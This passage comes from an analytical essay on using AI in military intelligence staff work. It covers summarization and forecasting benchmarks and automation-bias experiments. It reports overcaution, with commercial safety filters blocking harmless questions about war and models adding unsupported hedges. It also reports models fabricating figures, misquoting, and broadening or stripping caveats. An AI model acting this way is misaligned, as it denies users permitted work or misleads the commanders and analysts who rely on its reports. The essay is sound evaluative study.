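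The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common hostile sites are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 sites were hostile, 900 of the same detector's 1,350 alerts would be correct, or 67 percent. A trial on a range full of armoured vehicles can therefore make alerts look more trustworthy than they will be in a district with few such vehicles.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Checking the 585 alerts with such a sensor, equal in quality to the first, would leave about 81 true alerts and 25 false ones, so 77 percent would be right. It would also miss nine more hostile sites. Running the same model again on the same image would add little, because the shadow that resembled a gun barrel would still be there.

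The ten sites the detector missed are harder to learn from. Analysts find false alerts when they check them, but nobody has a reason to open the image of a site the software left unmarked. A unit that judges its detector only by checked alerts will not learn how much the detector misses.

### What summaries lose

The picture may contain thousands of records by this stage, and a summary has to leave most of them out. It can omit or invent things, and it can also drop the caveats.

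Caveats matter more when one assessment rests on another. If a conclusion needs three independent judgements to be true and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all three hold is 51 percent. A summary that removes "probably" from each judgement makes the conclusion look certain when it is only slightly more likely than not. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reports that a US Senate committee found this pattern in prewar intelligence on Iraq, where assessments built on earlier work without carrying its uncertainties forward, a practice the committee called "layering".

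The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that, according to the committee, the people who prepared the public version of the main 2002 estimate turned carefully qualified conclusions into blunt assertions and repeatedly left out experts' dissents.

A retelling can also reverse a fact. To show that a model can be right for the wrong reason, Pfaff repeats a well-known story about software that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Pfaff's version, which cites a company blog, puts the snow behind the huskies and treats the flaw as an accidental discovery. In the original experiment, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, the snow was behind the wolves, and the researchers had chosen the pictures that way to see whether people would notice the flaw. The example still supports Pfaff's point despite these errors.

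Fabrication is a different problem. A language model builds a sentence by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next, whether or not a source supports the result, so supported and unsupported sentences look alike. Pfaff gives the example of Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI. Donovan had no tools for calculating terrain effects or movement rates, so its language model would guess when a planner asked for them. A planner who read that a column needs six hours could not tell from the text whether the figure was guessed or calculated.

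Staff can catch some fabrications by comparing a summary with its sources, but this check misses errors that entered before the summary was written. A summary will pass if it accurately repeats a stale label or counts three copies of one report as three reports. Measuring how often current models omit or invent things requires tests with known answers.

### The triage trap

Ranking determines what the commander reads first and, in practice, what the commander never reads. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, calls this danger the "triage trap", in which an AI-enabled workflow determines which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any of them.

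Suppose software estimates a 45 percent chance that the vehicles at a river crossing are preparing to attack, a 35 percent chance that they are a supply column and a 20 percent chance that they are decoys. If the screen shows only the most likely explanation, the commander sees an attack force, even though the software estimates a 55 percent chance that the vehicles are something else.

Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, in which a commander can see several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the other targets never appear, so the commander's only task is to approve or reject the one on the screen. Talbert contrasts this with the Patriot missile crews of 2003, who had evidence against the machine's classification but gave that evidence too little weight.

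The distinction is less sharp than Talbert suggests. Writing for the Modern War Institute, the Army psychologist Michael Hay counts errors of omission as automation bias, and in those too something is missing from the output. The cases differ in whether the person could reasonably have found what was missing. An analyst who stops watching footage that is still on the next monitor has relied too much on the machine. But a commander who receives one option and has no way to open the others has little to be sceptical about. Training people to question recommendations might help the analyst, but the commander needs a system that shows the alternatives.

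Talbert describes an example of such filtering from a training exercise. Talbert played on the enemy side, whose AI system was monitoring a hotel's cameras. A member of the other team left by a side exit, head lowered and wearing a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera's feed below more confident matches elsewhere. After another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk. The analyst could correct the mistake because the low-ranked footage still existed and a separate sensor gave a reason to look. Talbert also cites the disputed reports about how quickly operators reviewed Lavender's recommendations.

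Software could also widen the commander's choice. Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* that planners working by hand are limited by their own team's expertise, and that AI can generate more courses of action from a wider range of perspectives. It can also play the enemy in a wargame. The gain in options is plausible, since a tired staff with eight hours to plan may develop only two or three. But they set aside questions of trust and transparency, and ten plans from one model may share an assumption that a second planner would have questioned. Whether the commander's choice widens depends on how different the plans are and how many remain after the ranking.

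### Why a track record may not be enough

Pfaff argues that staff can decide whether to trust some of the software in a headquarters, but not all of it, by looking at how often it has been right. Pfaff examines "computational reliabilism", which bases trust on four indicators: whether tests have verified and validated the model, whether it works in varied conditions, its history of success and failure, and expert judgement.

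These indicators suit a classifier, because analysts can compare its labels with the images and, after enough checks, learn how often it is right. Pfaff calls this straightforward in concept but difficult in practice, because accuracy measured in one environment may not hold in another. Maven's lower scores in snow are an example.

Staff cannot check forecasts of enemy intent or recommended plans this way beforehand, and the outcomes are also unreliable evidence, because even a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff argues that people then judge the output by how closely it matches their own experience. This favours recommendations they would have made anyway and gives them a reason to reject correct ones that surprise them.

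The argument seems strongest for plans, because a commander carries out one plan and never sees what the others would have achieved. It is weaker for forecasts of observable events. A staff can't check in advance whether a company will cross the river within 24 hours, but it could record 200 such forecasts and see whether the events it rated at 70 percent happened about 70 percent of the time. Weather forecasters routinely test their calibration this way.

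Military forecasts are harder to score, though. Comparable cases are few, enemies change their methods, and commanders act on what they read. If the software predicts a crossing and the commander shells the bridge, the company stays where it is and the forecast appears to have failed. Forecasts of the enemy's intention are even harder to score, because an enemy may intend to cross and then change its mind. A record of past forecasts is therefore useful evidence about some predictions, but much weaker evidence than a record of checked images.

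A good record can also lead people to check less. Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because human attention fades. But a more reliable tool can still let fewer errors through. If it errs once in 100 outputs and its users catch a tenth of the errors, 0.9 percent of outputs are wrong and undetected. If a worse tool errs ten times in 100 and its more alert users catch 80 percent of the errors, 2 percent get through. In this example, though, each error the more reliable tool makes is more likely to reach the commander.

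Pfaff instead proposes a set of metrics for judging how well people, software and procedures, taken as a whole, fit their environment. This is worth knowing, but the original difficulty remains because someone still has to decide whether a plan was good.

### Compared with what?

Human staffs make most of these errors without help from AI. In US reporting on Iraq, officers too often described the same secret source in different ways, which led analysts to believe they had more corroboration than they did, according to Kerr and colleagues. This is the same mistake as in the likelihood-ratio example. Analysts also accepted established assumptions uncritically, and heavily qualified judgements came to be treated as fact. People also anchor on the first explanation they hear, and a G-2 who briefs only one enemy course of action hides the others as effectively as a ranking program does.

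Adding a person does not always make a system safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues that the main risks of military AI lie in how people use it. But a catapult launch is a narrow, repeatable task, so engineers can test the computer's performance in ways they cannot test a reading of enemy intentions.

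A list of the software's possible faults is therefore not enough to reject it. A useful test would compare a staff with the software to a staff without it, giving both the same reports and the same amount of time, and check their pictures against what was really there. It should also measure how far each error spreads. A tired analyst's mistake may stay in one headquarters, while a faulty model can repeat its mistake in every headquarters that uses it, though developers who find the fault can correct it everywhere.

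How often these errors occur cannot be worked out from theory. The answers of 15, 31 and 19 percent follow from assumed numbers, and other assumptions would give other answers. Human behaviour is just as uncertain. Hay writes that nobody yet knows the full extent of automation bias in Army units under the stress of combat. Even to replace the 3 percent in the example of ageing records with a real figure, someone would have to draw a random sample of old entries, find out what each site is used for now and count the wrong labels.

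## Tests of AI summaries and forecasts against known answers

Researchers have measured some of these errors by scoring AI summaries of documents whose contents they already know, or AI forecasts of events whose outcomes they can look up. Nobody has to act on the output, so the scores measure the performance of the software, not of a staff using it. Nearly all the documents are civilian.

### How to score a summary

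A summary is faithful if its sources support everything in it. To measure this, graders usually split the summary into single claims and look for each one in the sources. The sentence "an enemy company of ten vehicles was at the northern crossing at 05:40" contains five claims: that the vehicles were hostile, that they formed a company, and their number, place and time. The infantry observer's report roughly supports the last three but not the first two, so the sentence scores 60 percent.

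A score based on the percentage of a summary's statements that are true ignores omissions, so a one-line summary that repeats a single true fact gets 100 percent. To count omissions, graders list the facts that a good summary needs and check how many of them appear. An intelligence officer and a logistics officer might write very different lists.

Readers also need to know whether an error rate is the share of claims that are wrong or the share of summaries that contain an error. If software gets 98 percent of claims right and its errors are independent, a summary of 20 claims still has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one error.

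Graders also disagree. In *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026), a test on intelligence-style reports, three analysts rated the same 100 question-and-answer pairs on a three-point scale. All three gave the same overall rating to only 54 pairs, mainly because they set different thresholds between "good" and "acceptable".

Many researchers use another language model as the grader because it can grade thousands of summaries cheaply, but the result can depend on which model they choose. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 found no fabrications in 1,000 summaries written by a small model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5 percent of the same summaries. When people reviewed 100 cases where the two grades differed, they agreed with Claude's grade 84 percent of the time.

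### Long documents

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries written by people with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources included very long texts, sets of documents and European laws in 24 languages. Raters who did not know who or what had written each summary ranked the human one above a given model's 66 to 90 percent of the time.

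On a five-point scale, summaries written by people scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower on coherence. This matters in a headquarters because a commander who has only the summary can judge its coherence but not its faithfulness.

The models also shortened the source less than people did and followed its order more closely. Human writers are more willing to move a fact from the last page to the first line, which is much of what a staff officer does when preparing a briefing.

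Four automatic claim-checking methods also scored the human summaries higher, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. These methods checked each claim against outside knowledge as well as the source. Liu and colleagues had good reason to do this, because human writers often add true background that a source-only check would count as fabrication. For intelligence work, however, a source-only check is better. If a summary gives the weight limit of a bridge, an officer needs to know which report the figure came from, even if it is right. Under a source-only check, the human summaries scored below the models' average on only one of the five collections, popular accounts of scientific papers, where the instructions had invited explanation.

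These results show that the best models of early 2026 still wrote worse summaries than careful human writers. Many headquarters, however, must choose between a model and a tired analyst with forty reports to read before 08:00, and the results don't show that the model would do worse in that case. They also don't give a simple error rate, because a summary can rank below another without containing a mistake.

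*Faithful by Design* (2026) reports a smaller test that did look for particular faults. One person scored 51 clinical-trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for six kinds of fault. Claims that the trial record did not support scored worst, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Because only one person graded so few summaries, the ranking of faults is more useful than the exact average.

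### News that changes by the hour

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to questions about the news. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity generated the answers in May and June 2025.

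The journalists found at least one significant problem, not necessarily a false statement, in 45 percent of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, in 31 percent of answers, which covers a missing link or a link to a page that does not support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20 percent, and missing context 14 percent. Gemini accounted for much of the total, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, against 30 to 37 percent for the other three. Among the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 percent seriously misquoted someone or named the wrong speaker.

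The assistants did worst on questions whose answers had changed. Leaving sourcing aside, 47 percent of their answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of their answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. Several answers named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, including one from Copilot that also gave the date he died. These failures are more relevant to staff work than the overall average, because a headquarters has to summarise information much like a casualty count that rises through the day.

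The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, whereas a good duty officer sometimes has to tell the commander that nobody knows yet.

The percentages warrant caution because the broadcasters who graded the answers are also in dispute with AI companies over the use of their journalism, and the answers drew on their own work. The products were also improving. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent about six months later. The EBU figures describe the products in mid-2025, when ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. Both models have had several successors, so the figures are not an estimate for today's software.

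### Lost caveats and invented ones

Summaries can also mislead by stating a claim more broadly than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals and collected 4,900 summaries. They checked whether the summaries dropped a limit on who a finding applies to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

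ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The Claude models did so in at most 20 percent, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared machine summaries with summaries of the same articles that medical experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the machine summaries. The proportion of summaries with a broad conclusion was higher by a smaller factor, because odds grow faster than proportions when an event is common.

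Changes of tense in summaries are worth counting. One original reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and the summary stated that it "does not significantly increase" them. A doctor might accept this. But in a situation report, changing "the bridge was intact at 05:40" to "the bridge is intact" could mislead readers, because several hours may have passed and the bridge could have been destroyed.

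Instructing the models not to introduce inaccuracies backfired and roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Claude was the only model unaffected. Setting the "temperature", which controls how random the wording is, to zero cut the odds by 76 percent. An officer typing into a chat window can easily add "be accurate" but usually cannot change the temperature.

Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025, and newer models may have the opposite fault. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) found that when GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote paragraphs from research papers, the models added qualifications that the original did not support. Removing only these additions from 144 rewrites shortened the text by 17 to 23 percent. Two AI reviewers then scored the shortened versions lower, by an average of 0.82 points out of ten, and by 1.12 points for soundness.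 If developers use reviewers like these to train their models, they could reward needless hedging.

Adding a "possibly" that wasn't in the original report is as much an error as dropping one that was. If the observer saw tanks clearly at 300 metres and the summary describes them as "what may have been armour", the commander will discount a good report. Rewriting a paragraph is a different task from summarising forty reports, so this result doesn't prove that current models hedge too much in summaries. But it does mean that staff can't assume summaries always err towards overconfidence.

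### Reports closer to staff work

Humanitarian agencies publish situation reports that resemble military ones, with dates, casualty figures, access problems and unmet needs. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, had two DeepSeek V4 models write daily reports on five disasters from social media posts, and compared 261 of these with 121 reports by professionals. Kumar measured completeness against a list of 15 topics drawn from professional practice.

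The machine reports looked complete in the topics they covered. For Cyclone Idai, which struck Mozambique in 2019, one grading model gave the best set of machine reports 0.827 out of 1 and the professional reports 0.821. That difference could easily be due to chance, and three other grading models scored the professional reports higher. The grading models also received shortened versions of long professional reports. When Kumar had 12 of these graded in full, their scores rose by an average of 0.056, much more than the machine reports' lead.

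For the three main disasters, the machine reports contained only 5 to 11 percent of the numbers in official reports from the same day. For deaths, injuries and missing people, the share ranged from 12.5 to 52 percent. In every comparison Kumar made, the machine reports also included their date, issuing organisation and place in a series less often than professional reports did.

Most of the missing figures had never been in the posts. A computer search found matches in the posts for 14 to 20 percent of the official figures, but when Kumar checked 25 of these matches by hand, 21 were coincidences, such as the same number counting something else. By contrast, of 25 sampled figures in the machine reports that matched a number in the posts, 24 came from the posts. The models had largely repeated their source correctly, so their reports would have scored well on a claim-by-claim check against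 it, even though they gave a poor account of the disaster.

Some popular automatic scores would have been misleading here. BERTScore measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference text. In all three main disasters, the machine reports that covered more topics tended to get lower BERTScores. A public competition for AI-written situation reports nevertheless bases half of its ranking on BERTScore.

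Solopova and colleagues tested a different task, answering an analyst's questions from a library of 415 published reports on wars, sanctions, cyberattacks and similar subjects. A standard keyword search put at least one of the right passages in its top ten results for 93 to 96 percent of questions. Finding all the relevant passages was harder, especially for questions about future risks, where the search found an average of 78 percent of those needed.

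They then gave six models the right passages and asked 250 questions. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, after a trial in which it agreed with the human analysts about as well as they agreed with one another. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, which had the highest overall score. "Flawed" covers everything from a minor fault to a useless answer.

| Type of question | What it asks for | Flawed answers |
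|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something the text states | 28% |
| Comparative | A comparison between things in the text | 38% |
| Inferential | A conclusion the text supports but does not state | 47% |
| Risk-oriented | A judgement about possible dangers | 70% |

The order fits Pfaff's distinction between puzzles and mysteries, but the last figure, 70 percent, is based on only roughly eleven answers. About 4 percent of the full collection concerns risk, and the 250 questions had the same mix of types. The models were also small or mid-sized ones that anyone can download, and Llama 3.3 dates from 2024. Larger commercial models would probably do better. Solopova and colleagues avoided commercial services when building the test because their safety filters often blocked harmless questions about war.

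*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on open-source intelligence, applies a more demanding standard. A finished intelligence product should let the reader trace every claim to a source, express confidence that matches its accuracy, show where sources disagree, and have been reviewed by an analyst. None of the surveyed papers demonstrated a system that met all four requirements. In one paper, models could draft usable text when sorting and searching reports, but none wrote an acceptable analysis of who was behind a complex cyberattack.

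Few published tests use actual military documents. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, gave Microsoft's Copilot a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report to summarise. They judged the summaries good, but did not score them or publish an error count. They also asked Copilot which military materials would benefit from summarising. When they repeated the conversation on another day, the list had changed for no apparent reason and now included field exercises and virtual-reality simulations.

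A changed list of suggestions does little harm, and Copilot was then running GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. The same behaviour in a summary would be more serious, because two officers who asked for a digest of the same reports could receive different ones, each leaving out something the other included. Consistent summaries could still be inaccurate. When Peters and Chin-Yee repeated their test, several models broadened conclusions about as often each time.

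### Raven Sentry

Predictions are easier to score than summaries in one respect, because events eventually show whether many of them were right. The best-known military example is Raven Sentry, a system that American intelligence officers in Afghanistan began developing in 2019, when troop withdrawals left fewer people to watch for attacks. Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel who had served there, described it in the journal *Parameters* in 2024.

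Raven Sentry learned from records of past attacks, some from the Soviet occupation of the 1980s, and searched unclassified information for similar conditions. Insurgents tended to return to the same places at the same times of year. According to Spahr, attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, there was little moonlight and it was not raining. The system combined these patterns with news reports, social media and commercial satellite images to warn of attacks on district and provincial centres.

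By October 2020, Raven Sentry had reached an accuracy of 70 percent. According to *The Economist* in 2024, this meant that when the software gave its strongest warning, a probability of 80 to 90 percent, an attack followed 70 percent of the time. Spahr considered this similar to human analysts' performance, though the software worked much faster.

The 70 percent figure is the share of Raven Sentry's strong warnings that came true, not the share of attacks it predicted. The figure is hard to interpret without the base rate of attacks, because in a violent war a warning that covers a whole district for several days will often come true by chance. The stated probabilities were somewhat too high, but the officers could correct this once they had enough cases.

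The project ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021. It showed that software could produce useful warnings about a recurring type of event with decades of records, but no such records exist for most of what a commander wants to know about an enemy's next move.

### Forecasting a war as it unfolded

Language models can attempt questions that lack a long statistical record, but testing them on past wars is difficult. Training text from 2024 includes how the events of 2022 turned out, and instructing a model to ignore that information does not reliably work. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tried to avoid this problem by using a war that began after the models' training had ended, the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel in early 2026.

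The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, from the eve of the first strikes to Iran's apology to its neighbours. For each moment, they gave five models only news articles published before it, from 12 outlets. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and the researchers dropped the oldest when the text became too long. The models answered three to five questions per moment about what would happen next, 42 in total, and gave a probability for each. The researchers labelled each event by whether it had happened when they finished the paper in mid-March, which allowed at least a week for it to occur.

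Each answer scores 1 minus the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.80 if the event happens and 0.20 if it doesn't. The average score over all models and questions was 0.72.

| Subject | Questions | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | Will Iran retaliate militarily? | 0.74 |
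| Spread and escalation | 13 | Will NATO become involved? | 0.67 |
| Economic effects | 9 | Will natural gas prices rise significantly? | 0.79 |
| Leadership and political signals | 7 | Will Iran pursue ceasefire talks? | 0.67 |

The models did best on economic effects, which follow from events fairly predictably. When Qatar stops producing gas, for example, buyers compete for what is left and the price rises. The models did worse on decisions that depended on what a few leaders wanted. They gave an average probability of 82 percent that Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, which it had not done by the cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that a formal withdrawal was unlikely in the near term, yet its score implies a probability of about 66 percent. The score may also reflect informal steps, but an officer who read only the number would have drawn a different conclusion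 from one who read only the text.

Some answers were hard to reconcile. On 27 February GPT-5.4 put the chance of direct American strikes on Iran at 75 percent. In reply to a separate question, it put the chance that Washington would prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action at 60 percent. The wording was loose enough that both could come true, but a planner would struggle to use the two figures together. Li and colleagues put each question to the model separately, so it answered each without seeing the other.

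A score of 0.72 is better than the 0.50 a model would get by answering 50 percent every time. The study has no human forecasters for comparison, so it is harder to tell whether 0.72 is good. Most of the questions were about whether the war would grow or spread, and it did grow, so someone who simply expected things to get worse might also have scored well.

The score that Li and colleagues call "calibration consistency" rewards exaggerated confidence. A forecaster who correctly believes that an event is 70 percent likely can expect to score 0.58 by saying so (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but 0.70 by claiming to be certain. The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, squares the distance between forecast and outcome, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The reward for exaggeration partly explains why GPT-5.4, which tended to give cautious probabilities,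 came last with 0.63 while the others scored 0.73 to 0.75. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold answers can inflate the score, and they advise against ranking the models by it.

Some later news also seems to have reached the models. At the second moment, 28 February, they were asked how likely Iran was to retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95 percent and listed Iranian missile strikes on American bases as already reported. It also named Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's new supreme leader, although the study's own timeline has him taking that position on 3 March. News sites often update an article under its original time stamp, which may explain the leak. The other four published answers to that question show no obvious sign of later knowledge. Any leak would raise the scores, and its extent is unknown.

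Hindsight could also have affected the questions. Li and colleagues picked the moments partly by asking five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly. Someone who already knows that Qatar stopped producing gas will think of asking about gas prices. A staff officer using a machine on 27 February had to work out what to ask it without knowing what would happen.

Each model answered each question only once. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have successors, and the Gemini model was a light version of 3.1, so the scores are a poor guide to the strongest models now available. The study is better evidence of which kinds of question are hard than of how well AI can forecast a war.

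### Public texts and secret ones

In some ways these tests are harder than headquarters work. The assistants in the EBU's test had to find their own sources on the open web, while a staff tool can work from a fixed set of dated, sourced reports. The models in Kumar's test had only social media posts, and no competent staff would write a casualty report from those alone. With better inputs, the same models would probably have produced better reports.

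In other ways the tests are too easy, because they use journal articles and published laws, which have been edited and were written to be clear to strangers. Field reports are full of abbreviations, local place names and half-finished thoughts. They contradict one another, whether because of a mistake, a lie or a difference of a few hours. A summary of a scientific paper follows one author's argument, but an intelligence summary may have to report that two sources disagree and that neither is obviously wrong.

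A model's training data may also include public material, so a correct answer about a well-known war can come more from training than from the documents supplied. The training data won't include last night's patrol reports, and anything the model fills in from general knowledge will be a guess.

The largest gap in these tests is deception. The journal articles were not written to fool anyone, and neither Kumar nor Li and colleagues planted false reports among the inputs. The closest case in the EBU test was accidental. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a Radio France comedy programme and presented its jokes as evidence. The comedians did not disguise their jokes, whereas an enemy using a dummy battery would try to make it look real. The experiments by Metales and colleagues did use false claims, but these concerned invented people.

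AI summaries of military reports are therefore likely to show the same kinds of error: mixing old facts with new ones, changing the strength of a claim, and covering every heading while missing the figures. The percentages from these tests are unlikely to carry over. A headquarters that wants its own error rate could run the software on old reports about events it has since investigated, and check each summary against both the reports and what turned out to be true.

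## Controlled experiments on people who receive machine advice

A wrong label or summary does harm only if somebody relies on it. Researchers can measure how often that happens in experiments by giving people advice known to be right or wrong and counting how often they follow it. Kahn and colleagues ran such an experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

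In May 2025, 236 cadets completed a survey that took most of them about 12 minutes. All were taking a compulsory international relations course, whose director had emailed 529 students and offered very little course credit for taking part. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who did the same exercise in 2022. To match the cadets, they kept only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

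Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. The correct answer depended on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants did ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to answer. They then received a recommendation from a supposed teammate and could keep their answer or change it.

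The recommendation varied in three ways. It came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and the advice was either right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, participants learned that their team could not reach them and went on to the next picture without a second chance. Because the conditions came up at random, the advice was right only about half the time, regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be.

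| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

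The cadets changed their answers less often than the public, and only the cadets paid much attention to how well tested the adviser was. Neither group clearly distinguished between the AI and the human. Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. The cadets were sensible to give more weight to a tested adviser, since they knew nothing else about it. But the adviser described as "extensively" tested was no more accurate than the other, so a sentence about testing nearly doubled the cadets' rate of switching. An exaggerated claim from a vendor might have the same effect on an officer.

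The paper's descriptive tables give higher rates of switching, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why the two sets of figures differ. The tables leave out the control rounds, in which nobody could switch, but including them would lower the rates only to about 12 and 20 percent. The lower figures are about half the higher ones. They may count only changes in one direction, such as from right to wrong, but this is a guess. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched roughly 60 percent as often as the public.

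### What counted as an error

Changing an answer is a mistake only if the first answer was right. The researchers counted mistakes only in the first five rounds, which were easier. In the later rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice against the picture, and accepting wrong advice might have been a reasonable guess. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the researchers coded following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion.

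The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds and the public in 143 of 1,592. These totals seem to include rounds in which the advice was right, so this mistake was impossible. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as sex, age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets still made the mistake less than half as often, but these higher rates are the better guide to how often people accept a wrong label.

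The rates of aversion are less informative. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to the number of easier rounds in which participants would have received any AI advice, including advice that matched their first answer. About 258 of the cadets' rounds would have had correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 cases of aversion. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, about 200 of those 258 rounds began with the correct answer. Keeping a correct first answer seems to have counted as rejecting the advice, so the cadets' 44 percent aversion rate may consist largely of cases in which they agreed with the AI.

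Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. They still conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, which the data don't establish. Aversion can be harmful, and they cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who rejected a correct identification of an airliner in 1988. But the experiment doesn't reliably measure how often aversion occurs.

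### Did West Point teach them this?

The cadets knew more about AI than the respondents to the original public survey. Thirty-three cadets (14 percent) answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, compared with 25 of about 9,000 people (about 0.3 percent) in the public survey. The cadets were also more doubtful about AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that it is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the public tended to agree.

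Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training may explain the lower error rate, though they say they cannot prove it. In their regression, being a cadet predicted fewer errors but a stronger background in AI did not, which gives some reason to doubt that the AI training made the difference. The study had no group of cadets who had missed the training, and people who get into West Point and then volunteer for a survey may already be more careful than average.

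Skill at the task may also have played a part. With only two possible answers, the public's practice score of 52 percent was barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The regression controls for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of ability.

Defense One (2026) reported the result with fewer reservations. Its article said that West Point's efforts to teach cadets about AI "seemed to work" and described the error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot". Participants actually read one-line identifications from an imaginary aircraft-recognition algorithm, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would treat a fluent paragraph from a chatbot.

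In an older review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey were less hopeful about training. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The two findings are compatible if training reduces the bias without removing it. The cadets still accepted wrong advice about one time in twelve, on pictures that contained the answer.

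### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which ran the aircraft exercise with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan and the United States. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence.

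The researchers combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. With other characteristics held constant, people at the bottom of the index had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent in the middle and fell to 16 percent at the top. For familiarity alone, such as having heard about AI from friends or the news, the rise and fall were steeper, from 19 percent to 29 and back to 22.

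These figures measure willingness to switch on the machine's advice, whether the switch corrected a mistake or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The people in the middle were therefore the easiest to persuade, but they did not necessarily show the most automation bias. A separate comparison comes closer to measuring good judgement. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that went from wrong to right, rather than from right to wrong, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

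Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background from 0 to 1, so the estimate for the few most knowledgeable people depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The West Point study could have tested that estimate, since its cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index. But its regression fitted only a straight-line relationship between AI background and errors, which could miss a rise followed by a fall.

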